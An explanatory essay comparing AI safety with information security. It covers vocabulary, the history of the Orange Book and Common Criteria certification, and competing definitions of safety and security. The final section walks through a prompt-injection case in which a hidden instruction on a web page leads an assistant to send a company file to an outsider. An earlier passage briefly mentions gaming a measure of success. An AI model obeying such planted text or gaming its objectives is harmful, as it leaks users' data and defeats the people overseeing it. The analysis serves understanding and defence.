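# AI safety and information security compared: vocabulary, standards and certification

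## What a mature safety practice consists of, and how information security acquired one

Information security is the protection of computer systems and data against people who try to read, alter or disable them. Practitioners divide this aim into confidentiality (controlling who reads information), integrity (letting only authorised people change it, in authorised ways) and availability (keeping the system running for its legitimate users). How much each matters depends on what the system is used for. The US National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) gave the example of a typesetting system, which needs confidentiality when it prints a company's secrets, integrity when it prints laws, and availability when it prints a daily paper.

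AI safety is the work of preventing AI systems from causing harm, whether through accident, misuse or goals their makers did not intend, though some people in the field define its scope differently. AI security is the narrower work of protecting AI systems against attackers. The theft of a model's files is a security failure, while a chatbot recommending a fatal dose of medicine to someone who asked an innocent question is a safety failure that involves no attacker.

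Information security has numbered lists of known faults, certificates and a profession of auditors. AI safety has few of these in settled form, and many people want it to adopt them. Help Net Security's *Be a good AI ancestor* (2026) argues that cybersecurity has already shown how to make AI safety enforceable by defining red lines, testing for them and proving compliance, though security's own history is messier than that advice suggests.

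### Five elements

A safety practice is mature when outsiders can check it without relying on the practitioners' word. Five things make that possible, and information security has all of them in some form.

Shared terms let two organisations understand a document in the same way. Information security has never had a fully shared vocabulary. Frangopoulos and Eloff found in *A Comparative Study of Standards and Practices Related to Information Security Management* that two of the field's best-known standards use the same words for different ideas. For example, "system" means the whole organisation, including its buildings and paper files, in one standard and a single computer installation in the other.

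People also need a way to identify and rank flaws. If each flaw has its own number, a hospital and its software supplier know they mean the same one, and the hospital can use severity scores to decide which flaw to fix first. Disclosure rules govern the time between discovery and repair. Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, then publishes it on an agreed schedule.

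Certification by accredited assessors gives buyers a judgment from someone other than the seller. Engineering norms, the last of the five, are habits that competent people follow even without inspection, such as shipping a product with its security features turned on. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* finds that aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity share a core of norms: build in redundancy, monitor continuously, and pair technical standards with governance that changes as evidence accumulates.

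### From standard to certifier to accreditor

Certification involves several separate parties. A standard is a published document of agreed terms, requirements or test methods, and one for electric kettles might limit how hot the handle may get. Certification is a third party's written statement that a product or organisation meets a standard. In the United States, a kettle's maker can send it to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose staff test it and, if it passes, let the maker put the UL mark on the base. Accreditation is the official recognition that a certifier is competent and impartial. An accreditation body examines the certifier, not the kettle, and checks whether the staff know how to run the tests, whether the instruments are accurate, and whether a large customer could influence the result.

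UL began because insurers could not rate the hazards of a new technology, electric lighting. No federal law required UL's tests in 1991, when the National Research Council described them, but manufacturers paid for them because the UL mark helped sell appliances.

Any link in this chain can fail. The standard may test for the wrong thing, the certifier may test carelessly, and without an accreditor anyone can issue and sell a mark. The last problem has already arisen in AI. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors and sees a loophole on this point in a White House accord on AI. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but a buyer with no such interest would have to ask the same question.

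A management-system standard covers how an organisation should run its processes, not the products it makes. A kettle factory could be certified to one and still make a dangerous kettle, because the assessor checks its procedures, not its kettles.

### How security built its practice

According to Baker in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, computers needed little protection beyond a locked room until the 1960s. Then time-sharing let several people use one machine at once, and defence and intelligence agencies began to ask how to keep classified data from ordinary users. The main parts of the modern practice followed over the next four decades or so.

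- 1970: The Ware report. A Pentagon task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation set out the problem of protecting secrets on shared computers.
- 1983: The Orange Book. The US Department of Defense published a scale of security ratings for computer products, which took its nickname from the colour of its cover.
- 1988: CERT/CC. After a self-copying program, the Internet worm, broke into several thousand machines, the Pentagon's research agency funded a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to such attacks.
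- 1995: BS 7799. The British Standards Institution issued a code of practice for managing information security across a whole organisation. The International Organization for Standardization adopted its first part in 2000, and the second part, the basis for certificates, became ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005.
- 1999: CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, started a public list that gives each known software vulnerability a unique number.
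- 2005: CVSS (the Common Vulnerability Scoring System). A US government advisory council launched a common scale for severity, from 0 to 10.
- 2013: ATT&CK. MITRE began a catalogue of the techniques that attackers have used in real intrusions.

The figure of "three decades" for information security's experience is right if counting starts with BS 7799, which dates from 1995 and whose successor is still used for certification. It excludes earlier work such as the Orange Book, which is 43 years old, and the Ware report, which is 56.

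Information security acquired the parts of its practice in an odd order. The Pentagon had a rating scale for products 16 years before CVE gave their vulnerabilities common numbers, and 22 years before CVSS offered a common severity score. The parts also came from unrelated places: a defence ministry, a university, a British standards body and a non-profit. One committee tried to plan the whole practice but did not succeed.

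### "Computers at Risk" and the principles that nobody finished

*Computers at Risk*, published by the US National Research Council in 1991, argued that it made no sense to treat security and safety as separate problems. The report covered accidents as well as espionage and theft. Its list of failures included the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose faulty software gave patients more than a hundred times the typical dose and caused at least three deaths.

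The National Research Council complained mainly that computing had no generally accepted body of prudent practice like the one accountants had. The Department of Defense had written down what it required for confidentiality, but the Council found no such statement for other needs, such as holding individuals accountable or recovering after a failure. Managers who had never seen good controls did not ask for them, and vendors had little reason to build what few customers requested.

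The first of the National Research Council committee's six recommendations was therefore to write a set of Generally Accepted System Security Principles, or GSSP. The committee sketched what they might contain. Every system would identify each user, at least by password, and keep a log of security events that nobody could alter. An unrelated agency would audit the system without warning. Where lives depended on a system, its makers would list the dangerous states it could enter and estimate the probability and severity of each. An assessor could check most of this. For evaluation, the committee wanted an outside team to examine a product's design, followed by systematic tracking of faults found in use. Two of the Orange Book's lower ratings, C2 and B1, would serve as a stopgap.

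The committee took three institutions as models. Building codes served mainly as an example of what to avoid. American municipalities enforce their own codes, competing organisations write the model texts, and the National Research Council concluded that this arrangement holds back technical progress. The codes also illustrate the choice between performance and specification standards, which every standard writer faces. A performance standard states the result, for example that walls must hold back a fire until the occupants are out. Builders can meet it however they like, but only a fire can truly test whether they have. A specification standard names the material, such as a double layer of sheetrock. An inspector can easily check for that, but the standard excludes better materials invented later.

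UL, the second model, was a private evaluator that started without a legal mandate and later won the government's recognition. The closest model was the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes US accounting rules. Companies that raise money in regulated markets must follow those rules, and the accounting profession maintains them partly because the government might otherwise write its own.

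The committee called that kind of pressure a "forcing function" and admitted that security had none. Security had no organised profession with privileges to lose, far less money was directly at stake, and neither a disaster nor a threat of regulation was pushing anyone to act. A liability crisis for vendors might create that pressure.

The National Research Council proposed a new Information Security Foundation to write the principles and evaluate products against them, having rejected each of the existing candidates for the job. The National Security Agency put national security first, and its evaluation centre had just shrunk. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lacked the money and had agreed not to compete with the Orange Book process. Vendors had shown no leadership. The foundation would therefore be private and non-profit, with a charter from Congress and income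 from subscriptions and evaluation fees.

Congress never chartered it. An international committee took up the principles in 1992 and, according to Frangopoulos and Eloff, published a first version in 1997 and a second in 1999. The plan had three layers: broad principles for those who govern an organisation, functional ones for its managers, and detailed ones for the specialists who do the work. The second version contained only the upper two layers, and the project was then nearly inactive for four years.

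The Information Systems Security Association (ISSA), a professional society, took over the project and renamed it the Generally Accepted Information Security Principles (GAISP). InternetNews' *IS Group Takes Stewardship of Security Accounting* reported that ISSA would finish the work soon. According to Tech Monitor, ISSA's representatives said that the industry had acknowledged the need for such principles only in the previous 12 to 24 months, more than a decade after the committee had asked for them. In December 2003, the chairman of the original committee was still saying that drafting of the detailed layer was about to begin. Security Today's *A Glimmer of Hope* (2015), by the information security officer of the city of Tampa, says the project ended sometime between 2004 and 2007. The article names about a dozen rival frameworks that existed by then and complains that there were so many.

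NIST had meanwhile written a version for federal agencies. *Generally Accepted Principles and Practices for Securing Information Technology Systems* (Swanson and Guttman, 1996) set out eight principles and fourteen practices. Two of the principles are that computer security should be cost-effective and that organisations should reassess it periodically. It is hard to imagine a system failing an evaluation against either, and Swanson and Guttman did not intend the principles to give specific answers. The practices, written as a checklist, were more concrete, but only as a starting point for each organisation's own rules. NIST withdrew the document in 2018 and moved revised parts of it into other publications. At some point three more professional bodies issued twelve principles of their own, which SecurityWeek described as the first in its headline, *Industry Organizations Issue First Information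 Security Principles*.

People in security agreed on general principles several times, but the detailed layer that an evaluator would have needed apparently never appeared. BS 7799 and its successors came to cover much of what GSSP was meant to cover. As management-system standards, however, they certify how an organisation works and do not test its products.

### AI safety's shorter history

AI safety has had about ten years to mature. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, turned general worries about accidents into five research problems, including how to keep a cleaning robot from breaking things as it moves around or from gaming the measure of its success. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers and found that output had grown since 2016, though they trace many of the field's concerns to much older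 work in safety engineering. Governments became involved in 2023, when Britain founded an AI Safety Institute and the United States announced one within NIST. These are now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The American institute made testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and Axios reported in May 2026 that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined them (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). Under these agreements, CAISI evaluates models before release. The government negotiates the terms with the companies, and by then it had renegotiated the two 2024 agreements to suit new policy.

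### Flaw, hazard, vulnerability, incident

Both fields need words for what goes wrong, and four of these words overlap enough to cause confusion. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot is instructed never to recommend more than the maximum dose on the packet, but in very long conversations it sometimes recommends a higher one. That behaviour is a flaw. "Flaw" is the broadest of the four terms and covers any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a violation of a safety or security policy. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting system, adds that the policy may be explicit or implicit. The chatbot would therefore have the flaw even if nobody had written the dose limit down, although the pharmacy could then more easily dispute that it was one.

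The same behaviour is a hazard, a condition that may lead to harm with or without an attacker. A parent who has spent an hour asking about a child's fever could get the wrong figure. If the chatbot also reads customer reviews, and a hidden command in a review can make it drop the dose limit for everyone who asks about that product, it has a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker can exploit.

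An incident is an event that has caused harm, loss or a policy violation. If the parent gives the dose and the child ends up in hospital, that is an incident. Strictly, it is also an incident when the chatbot names the dose to a customer, because that alone breaks the pharmacy's policy.

Usage is looser than this in practice. Longpre and colleagues define both hazard and vulnerability as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference is that safety engineers say "hazard" and security professionals say "vulnerability". In 1991, the National Research Council had defined a vulnerability more narrowly, as whatever leaves a system open to attack. The older wording is more useful to whoever has to make the repair, because preventing an attack does not necessarily remove a hazard that involves no attacker. If the pharmacy stops its chatbot from reading reviews, the tired parent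 will still get the wrong dose.

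## The Orange Book and the Common Criteria: security's attempt to certify products

The Orange Book of 1983, formally the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, set the precedent for governments to examine commercial computer products and rate their security. Its international successor, the Common Criteria, is still in use. Steven Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) is an insider's history of the American scheme and shows some sympathy for the companies that had to have their products evaluated. Lipner wrote about the underlying problem for MITRE in 1971, reviewed the Orange Book before publication and later led Microsoft's programme for developing secure software.

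### Secrets on a shared computer

The US Air Force's Military Airlift Command mostly carried ordinary cargo and passengers, but it sometimes used the same aircraft and crews for classified missions. By 1970 it was expecting new mainframe computers, and it wanted to plan both kinds of flight on them while people without security clearances were logged in. The Ware report had just advised against this, because its task force believed that no existing technology could protect classified data on a machine open to uncleared users. The Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon had a milder form of the problem, because its programmers had only Secret clearances and the analysts who would use their programs worked with Top Secret data.

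An Air Force panel led by Jim Anderson and Ted Glaser proposed a solution in 1972, the reference monitor. This is a mechanism that stands between the users and programs on a computer and the information they ask for. It has to meet three requirements:

- It checks every access to information against the security policy.
- It protects itself from tampering.
- It is small and simple enough for people to analyse and test completely.

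An operating system contains far too much code for anyone to examine exhaustively, so designers would have to put all the security decisions in a small core, called the security kernel, and examine that.

Meanwhile, researchers at MITRE and elsewhere worked out what policy the monitor should enforce. On most computers, whoever owns a file decides who else may read it, which is called discretionary security. Under mandatory security, the system gives every user a clearance and every file a label, and the owner of a Top Secret file cannot show it to someone with a lower clearance. A program handling Top Secret data also cannot write to a file that people with lower clearances can read. Without that second rule, an honest analyst could unknowingly run a program that copied secrets to a file a spy could read.

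The Air Force first tried to have such a system built through Project Guardian, which was to restructure Multics, a time-sharing system that Honeywell sold, around a security kernel. The funding collapsed in 1976. The Pentagon's research agency then paid contractors to develop several other secure systems. In the late 1970s Steve Walker, an official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, changed the strategy so that the government would publish criteria and commercial vendors would build products to meet them. Lipner could not establish exactly what prompted the change, but vendors found it less objectionable than building to government specifications. In 1981 the Department of Defense opened an evaluation centre within the National Security Agency.

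### From D to A1

The Orange Book sorted products into seven classes. Each class combined security features with a level of assurance, meaning justified confidence that the features work, based on evidence others can check. A May 1982 draft and a speech that month by Roger Schell, the evaluation centre's deputy director, gave examples of systems that might reach each class. The table lists these examples beside the number of evaluations Lipner counts between 1984 and 1998.

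| Class | Main demand | Example from 1982 | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | None | Any unevaluated product | – |
| C1 | Basic discretionary controls | Unix | 1 |
| C2 | Controls and records for each individual user | RACF, an IBM add-on | 32 |
| B1 | Security labels and mandatory controls | A modified Honeywell mainframe system | 28 |
| B2 | Mandatory controls throughout a carefully structured system | Multics, as modified for the Pentagon | 6 |
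| B3 | A full reference monitor | Multics, had Project Guardian succeeded | 5 |
| A1 | A formally specified and verified design | SCOMP, a secure Honeywell minicomputer | 4 |

C2 mattered most in practice. *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* (1987), by the federal committee NTISSC, reduced it to four main features. The system identifies each user individually, logs security-related events, limits each user to the information they are authorized to see, and prevents one user from obtaining data that another has left behind. B1 added the labels and the mandatory rules. B2 extended them to every resource a program could reach. It also required a trusted path, a way for users to be sure they are typing a password into the real system and not into a program imitating it.

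The drafts also included an A2 class, which would have required a development team with security clearances and mathematical verification of the product down to its source code. The published Orange Book reduced it to a speculative section on what might lie beyond A1.

The evaluation centre's staff expected vendors to have their existing products rated C2, add labels to reach B1, and then begin the real work on B2 and above. They called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels". Their plan depended on customers wanting mandatory controls once they could buy them.

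### What counts as a "named object"?

The first results included a surprise. The draft had used IBM's RACF, which controlled access to files on the company's mainframes, as its example of a C2 product, but in 1984 the evaluators rated it C1. No other product ever received that rating. The surviving documents include no reason, but people at the time talked about leftover data. When a payroll clerk deletes a file, the salaries can stay on the disk until something overwrites them, and whoever gets that space next may be able to read them. RACF did not prevent this. IBM's engineers thought that preventing it would slow the machine too much, although a competing product, ACF2, did prevent it and received its C2 rating at about the same time.

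IBM could have foreseen that problem by reading the Orange Book closely, but other disputes were harder to predict. Class C2 required control over access to "named objects", such as files and programs. The people who wrote and reviewed that phrase had mostly worked on the same military projects since the 1970s and knew what they meant by it. The evaluators who applied it were different people, and the vendors had their own reading. One dispute was whether a channel through which two running programs exchange data was a named object, in which case the vendor had to add access controls to it and log its use. Another was whether the rules on logins and logs applied to the operators in the machine room, who could pick up a tape and leave.

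Examples might have settled some of this, but the centre had removed them from the later drafts. In 1985 its staff opened an online forum where vendors and evaluators could discuss what the Orange Book meant, and by 2000 it had more than 2,500 entries. A 1988 entry defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant". The government also published supplementary guides with covers in other colours. NIST's catalogue entry for the 1985 edition lists several, including a Lavender Book on distributing trusted systems, a Purple Book on formal verification and a Blue Book with a questionnaire for product evaluations.

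One former vendor employee told Lipner that evaluators "made up" an interpretation whenever a product did not work as they thought it should. The company had a separate computer used only for administration, with no untrusted users or software on it, but the evaluators still insisted that its security software be isolated from everything else on the machine. This is one side's recollection, and Lipner notes that most of the forum's entries were technical and not hostile. The evaluators were trying to be rigorous and consistent, but the working standard had become the Orange Book plus several years of rulings, and vendors found the process for making those rulings opaque even after the centre formalised it.

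Paperwork grew in the same way. For C2 and B1, the Orange Book required only a user guide, an administrator manual, test records and some limited design documents. By the mid-1980s, evaluators wanted detailed design documents even at these classes, arguing that they could not otherwise understand a product well enough to judge it. Commercial developers often had no such documents, or had out-of-date ones. So vendors hired people to write documents for the purpose of passing the evaluation, and the engineers who built the products did not work from them.

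### "C2 by '92"

By 1990, seven years after the Orange Book's publication, evaluators had completed 20 evaluations, 12 of them at C2. Three products had reached B1, one of them twice. Only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, and one secure network product had a rating of B2 or higher.

The centre lowered its target to C2. The NTISSC policy of July 1987 gave federal agencies and their contractors five years to provide C2 protection on any shared system where users had different rights to classified or sensitive information. Agencies could grant themselves written exceptions if the change would be too expensive or technically unsound. The policy, known by the slogan "C2 by '92", seems to have worked. Evaluators completed 17 evaluations in 1994 and 11 in 1995, compared with a previous high of six in a year. They completed 76 from 1984 to 1998, including repeat evaluations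 of successive versions. Agencies had to do little to comply, because most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated and a government buyer would have struggled to find one without a C2 rating.

Demand for the higher classes never developed. Digital Equipment cancelled the last high-security evaluation by a major vendor in 1990 because too few customers wanted the product. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system for personal computers, then gave it to a consulting firm founded by Steve Walker, who had championed commercial evaluation. Commercial customers did not need mandatory controls and would not use them.

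Military customers had trouble with the mandatory controls too. The US Naval Research Laboratory tried a system built on the mandatory model for handling military messages, a task much like email, and found it almost unusable. Message handlers constantly need to move information between security levels, for instance to quote an unclassified paragraph from a secret report. The designers could get round the rules by exempting "trusted" programs, but each exemption weakened the mathematical argument that the system was secure. The controls reportedly helped in the Pentagon data centre, where programmers and analysts had separate jobs and fixed clearances.

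A C2 rating also covered less than a buyer might suppose. Schaefer, who contributed to the Orange Book, writes in his retrospective *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes were explicitly for standalone computers. Microsoft's Windows NT earned a C2 rating in the 1990s, when offices were networking their computers and then connecting them to the internet. Schneier (2001) pointed out in *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World* that the rating applied only to a machine with no network connection and no removable media. Few customers probably used Windows NT that way.

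### ITSEC and the Common Criteria

Only American vendors could submit products to the Orange Book centre, so other countries set up their own schemes. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom harmonised theirs in 1990 as the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria, or ITSEC. The Orange Book bundled features and assurance into one class, but ITSEC rated them separately, so a product with few features could still earn a high rating for how well it implemented them. According to *Musings on a Book of Orange* (2013), a blog post for the Orange Book's thirtieth anniversary, the bundles were well thought out but fitted badly outside their intended uses.

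A vendor selling on both sides of the Atlantic now had to pass two evaluations. Governments began negotiating a common scheme in the early 1990s, and by the end of the decade the Common Criteria had replaced both the Orange Book and ITSEC. Unlike ISO/IEC 27001, it certifies products. The vendor writes a security target, which describes what the product is supposed to protect and against what. The target often follows a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls. An evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicates how thoroughly examiners evaluated the product. Member countries recognize each other's certificates.

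Government teams carried out the Orange Book evaluations, but private laboratories do most of the evaluation work under the Common Criteria. In the United States, as Hardy explained to users of Cray supercomputers, a government programme approves the laboratories, gives them technical guidance and validates their results. In certification generally, approving testers is called accreditation. The programme approved its first four laboratories in 2000. By the time Hardy wrote, there were eight, and about 50 products had passed.

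Early Common Criteria evaluations nevertheless resembled the old ones, with the same heavy design documents and frequent rulings on interpretation. In the late 1990s, an industry of researchers grew up to find security holes in commercial products. Lipner writes that their work made it evident that evaluated products did no better under attack than others. This is the most damaging finding in this history, but it deserves some caution because Lipner supports it with a 2008 talk at the Common Criteria's own conference and gives no figures. Widely used products were also the most likely both to be evaluated and to attract attackers, which would make evaluated products look worse in a simple comparison. Still, the people who ran the schemes believed the finding, and it is plausible, because an evaluator could confirm that the access controls were present and correctly designed, while an attacker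 needed only one programming mistake in millions of lines of code.

Some national schemes were questioning the process by 2005. Kash (2007) complained in *Faulty criteria*, a column for government technology managers, that the Common Criteria put form before content and was too rigid to keep up with changing technology. The member countries looked at alternatives and eventually decided that detailed examination based on design documents brought no benefit. They moved to protection profiles that narrowly specify particular features and prescribe the tests for each.

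In March 2014 the American scheme went further, announcing that broad evaluation of general-purpose operating systems, the main business of the Orange Book centre, did not improve security enough to justify its cost. Laboratories would instead run tightly specified tests of particular features. The scheme's operator issued a heavily revised set of requirements the following year, and the version in NIAP's *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2022) added requirements for two-factor authentication and compatibility with separate modules, such as one for Bluetooth. Narrow tests give more consistent results and cost less, but they provide no official answer to the original question of whether the operating system as a whole can keep information secret.

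### Passports, chips and switches

The Common Criteria arrangement has kept gaining members. Lipner counted 26 countries, and Common Criteria's *News and Events* reported the thirty-sixth, Cyprus, in August 2025. Nearly all of the growth has come from countries that accept certificates without issuing any. Seventeen countries ran evaluations when Lipner wrote, and 18 did in March 2023.

Britain, one of ITSEC's founders, stopped issuing certificates in 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre said that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security overall, that few British buyers or developers wanted it, and that running a national scheme was no longer a good use of its resources. Britain still recognises other countries' certificates.

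Certificates issued under the arrangement also go out of date, because each describes one version of a product on one date, while vendors keep patching their software and attackers learn new methods. Since June 2019, certificates have moved from the international list to an archive after five years unless the vendor extends them. The member countries also published a new edition of the criteria in 2022.

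Unlike Britain, the European Union has built its first common cybersecurity certification scheme on the Common Criteria. The scheme, called EUCC, is voluntary and builds on an evaluation framework that 17 member states already used, according to *EUCC Certification Scheme* by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Products can be certified at the "substantial" or "high" level, depending on the risk of their intended use. Member states could issue certificates from 27 February 2025, and ENISA's *First EUCC Cybersecurity Certificates Set Sails from France* (2025) announced the first two that April. One was for a Thales smart card used in tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours, according to the company's *Introducing EUCC*. EUCC then replaced the older agreement between national schemes, with a transition period that ended in January 2026.

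ENISA's public register, *EU Cybersecurity Certificates*, listed 112 certificates in 2026. Most of the first fifty entries are for chips, smart cards and the software inside electronic passports. The rest include smart meter gateways, network equipment and a security camera, but none is an operating system for ordinary computers. About 350 Common Criteria certificates are issued each year, over 60% of them from Europe, according to ENISA figures quoted in Digital Watch's *European Commission launches EU cybersecurity certification scheme for ICT products*.

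Two certificates dated 1 June 2026 in sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a database with almost 7,000 records, illustrate how far the member countries' practices have diverged. The American one covers the operating system of a Juniper network switch at EAL1, the lowest level, and is valid for two years. The French one covers passport software on a smart card at EAL4+ and is valid for five. The American level reflects the policy of narrow testing more than any doubt about Juniper, so a buyer who compared the two levels without knowing the policy would draw the wrong conclusion. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page directs purchasers to the security target and the certification report for details of what was evaluated.

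Detailed evaluation has lasted longest for products small enough to examine closely, which is consistent with the reference monitor's third requirement. A passport chip does a few fixed tasks, has a clear boundary and changes slowly, so a laboratory can examine most of it. The same is true of a separation kernel, a very small piece of software that keeps programs on one computer apart and is closely related to the security kernels of the 1970s. Germany certified one at EAL4+ in April 2026, according to a company announcement on PresseBox.

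Whether certification can spread further may depend on law. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for a wide range of digital products, and ENISA's *News* page lists a call for companies to join pilot evaluations that connect the voluntary certificates with the Act. ENISA has also published guidance on which changes to a certified product count as minor or major, a question software vendors face with every update.

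### Was it worth it?

Lipner judges the Orange Book against two possible aims. It failed almost completely to produce a rich supply of highly secure systems with mandatory controls, and as of 2014 the only survivor was a descendant of SCOMP. There is a better case that it succeeded in getting vendors to put security features in ordinary products, since most major vendors sought C2 ratings and the features that C2 required are now common.

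The second claim is the best defence of the regime. The 2013 anniversary post makes a similar one, that awareness of security and C2's features spread but the habit of designing for assurance did not. Almost any office computer now has individual logins, file permissions and an event log. How much of this the Orange Book caused is unclear, and Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added the features anyway. One reason to think they would have is that RACF, ACF2 and a third add-on with similar controls were already on sale when the 1982 draft cited them as examples. But those were extras for expensive mainframes, and a federal deadline gave every operating-system vendor a reason to include such controls as standard. The Orange Book most likely sped up and standardised a change that vendors had already begun.

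Lipner weighs these gains against the effort that researchers and vendors put into mandatory security, formal models of it, excessive documents and discretionary features that customers never used. The government was too small a customer to change how vendors built their products, and neither commercial nor government buyers valued the changes it asked for. Lipner concludes that the negatives appear to outweigh the positives, but allows that international cooperation on evaluation might shift the balance in the long run. The European register modestly supports that hope for chips and cards.

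Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, gave a slightly kinder verdict in a 2025 paper for people writing rules for AI. Baker writes that setting standards and testing systems against them is still the closest thing computer security has to an answer, but that it has been "at best a partial success". Baker attributes the failures largely to politics and policy, and expects them to tell us a good deal about how AI standards will succeed and fail. Microsoft commissioned the paper as one of eight case studies, which also cover fields such as aviation, medicines and nuclear power. In its summary, Microsoft repeats Baker's remark that early design choices carry the "DNA" of the moment they were made, and adds that such choices are hard to undo. The Orange Book fits that description, since a requirement that began with classified flights shaped the ratings of commercial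 software into the 1990s.

Microsoft also contrasts cybersecurity with aviation and medical devices, where products must pass strict tests before they may be used. Those tests give strong assurance but are slow to adapt. In cybersecurity, testing more often serves to inform people about risks than to trigger enforcement. Microsoft has an interest in this more flexible model because it sells AI systems and would be subject to whatever tests governments choose. The history of the Orange Book gives the model some support, because the strict approach produced ratings for products that few people wanted. But compulsion also had some success, since the number of C2 products rose sharply only after the government told its agencies to use them.

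## The words: safety, security, alignment and risk

Evaluators and vendors all had to use the Orange Book, and they argued for years over its phrase "named object". People who work on AI have no equivalent document, and they disagree even about the word "safety". For example, a company might give an AI assistant access to its files and the web. An employee asks the assistant to summarise a web page where someone has hidden an instruction to send a file to an outside address, and the assistant sends the file. Practitioners call this prompt injection. Whether they call the leak a failure of safety or of security depends on whose definitions they follow.

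### One leaked file under four definitions

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) proposes definitions of "safety" and "security" based on intent, to end the confusion between the two terms. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines them for organisations that have to defend AI systems. The standards bodies ISO and IEC define safety and information security in separate documents, which *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026) summarises. Safety engineering, which deals with hazards in aircraft and reactors, has an older definition of safety, and *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) gives the version that dominates in industry.

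| Source | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Avoiding unintended harm to people, environments or institutions | Resisting intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations |
| Chang and colleagues | Behaving ethically, reliably, fairly and transparently, in line with human values | Keeping AI accountable and protecting it from unauthorised use and from loss of availability or integrity |
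| ISO and IEC, from Zhao | Freedom from intolerable risk | Preserving the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information |
| Safety engineering, from Fearnley and Habli | Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment | – |

Lin and colleagues classify the leak as a security failure because someone planted the instruction on purpose. They explain the distinction between safety and security with a message from Alice to Bob. If noise on the line might garble the message, Alice can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, and Bob can repeat the calculation on what he receives. The checksum is useless against Eve, who can alter the message and calculate a matching checksum, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Accidents and attacks require different defenses, which is a good reason to classify failures by intent.

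The damage often doesn't show whether anyone intended it. Suppose the web page was innocent and told a firm's contractors to email their timesheets to a certain address. An assistant that mistook this for an order to itself could send a file to the same stranger. Stopping the assistant from obeying text that it should only read would prevent both leaks. The leak is a safety failure if the page was innocent and a security failure if it was malicious, but an employee who discovers it may not know which.

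Cisco's framework puts prompt injection in its security half, under an attacker objective that Chang and colleagues call goal hijacking. The safety half lists 25 categories of harmful content, and one group of these includes data that nobody meant to release, such as contracts, internal manuals and credentials. A prompt injection that leaks a contract therefore belongs in both halves. The overlap is deliberate, because attackers often use a technical exploit to produce harmful content.

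Intent does not matter under the ISO and IEC definitions. Information security has failed because the file has lost its confidentiality. Safety has also failed if the risk was intolerable, so a safety engineer would first ask what was in the file. A leaked marketing plan doesn't harm anyone's health or damage equipment, but a leaked list of addresses from a women's refuge could get someone killed.

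A safety team and a security team can both report a "low risk" after doing quite different work. ISO and IEC treat risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. An engineer can often estimate the probability for a valve from how often such valves have failed. Past frequency is a poor guide to prompt injection, because attackers will use it more once they learn that it works, and will aim it at the most valuable files. Security teams therefore look for evidence that they have considered the likely threats and closed the paths an attacker could take.

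The field also disagrees about whether deliberate misuse is a safety or a security problem. When a criminal asks a chatbot to write malware, Lin and colleagues call it a security problem because the criminal means harm, even though nobody is stealing or altering the model. They note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts such misuse as a safety problem, because its use of "safety" includes keeping AI from "being used for nefarious purposes".

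### Has "safety" crept?

The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual widening in meaning of words about harm. "Bullying" once meant intentional, repeated aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. Its meaning widened horizontally, to new kinds of behaviour such as shunning a colleague or abusing someone online, and vertically, to milder acts that might happen once or without intent. Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" has widened in both directions in AI.

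They measure the change against safety science because many researchers regard AI safety as an extension of it, industrial standards such as IEC 61508 already use its definition of safety, and its practitioners broadly agree on what the word means. Under that definition, a safe system may still carry some risk, as long as the risk is acceptable for its industry and use. The definition mostly covers direct physical harm, but it also includes severe psychological injury, such as trauma, and damage to property and the environment.

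Fearnley and Habli give systemic injustice and existential risk as examples of horizontal creep. The discussion paper for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit listed bias and labour market disruption among the harms to assess. That year the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked the government for an "expansive" definition of AI safety, and its own categories of harm included poor labour practices in the AI supply chain. Others use "AI safety" mainly to mean preventing catastrophe. The European Network for AI Safety describes it as safeguarding humanity from uncontrollable AI. Examples of vertical creep include proposals to test models for their effects on users' emotional wellbeing, and benchmarks that include offensive language.

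These quotations show that people use the word in these ways, but not how common each use is or when it began. The case for creep is also weaker for existential risk than for the other harms. Human extinction is obviously harm to human health, so Fearnley and Habli have to rely on the accompanying worries about lost autonomy and meaning to call existential risk a new kind of harm. Lin and colleagues trace "AI safety" back to debates in the mid-2000s about hypothetical machines with general intelligence. If they are right, the term covered catastrophe from the start, and bias, labour practices and hurt feelings were added later. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety, as well as following one word over time.

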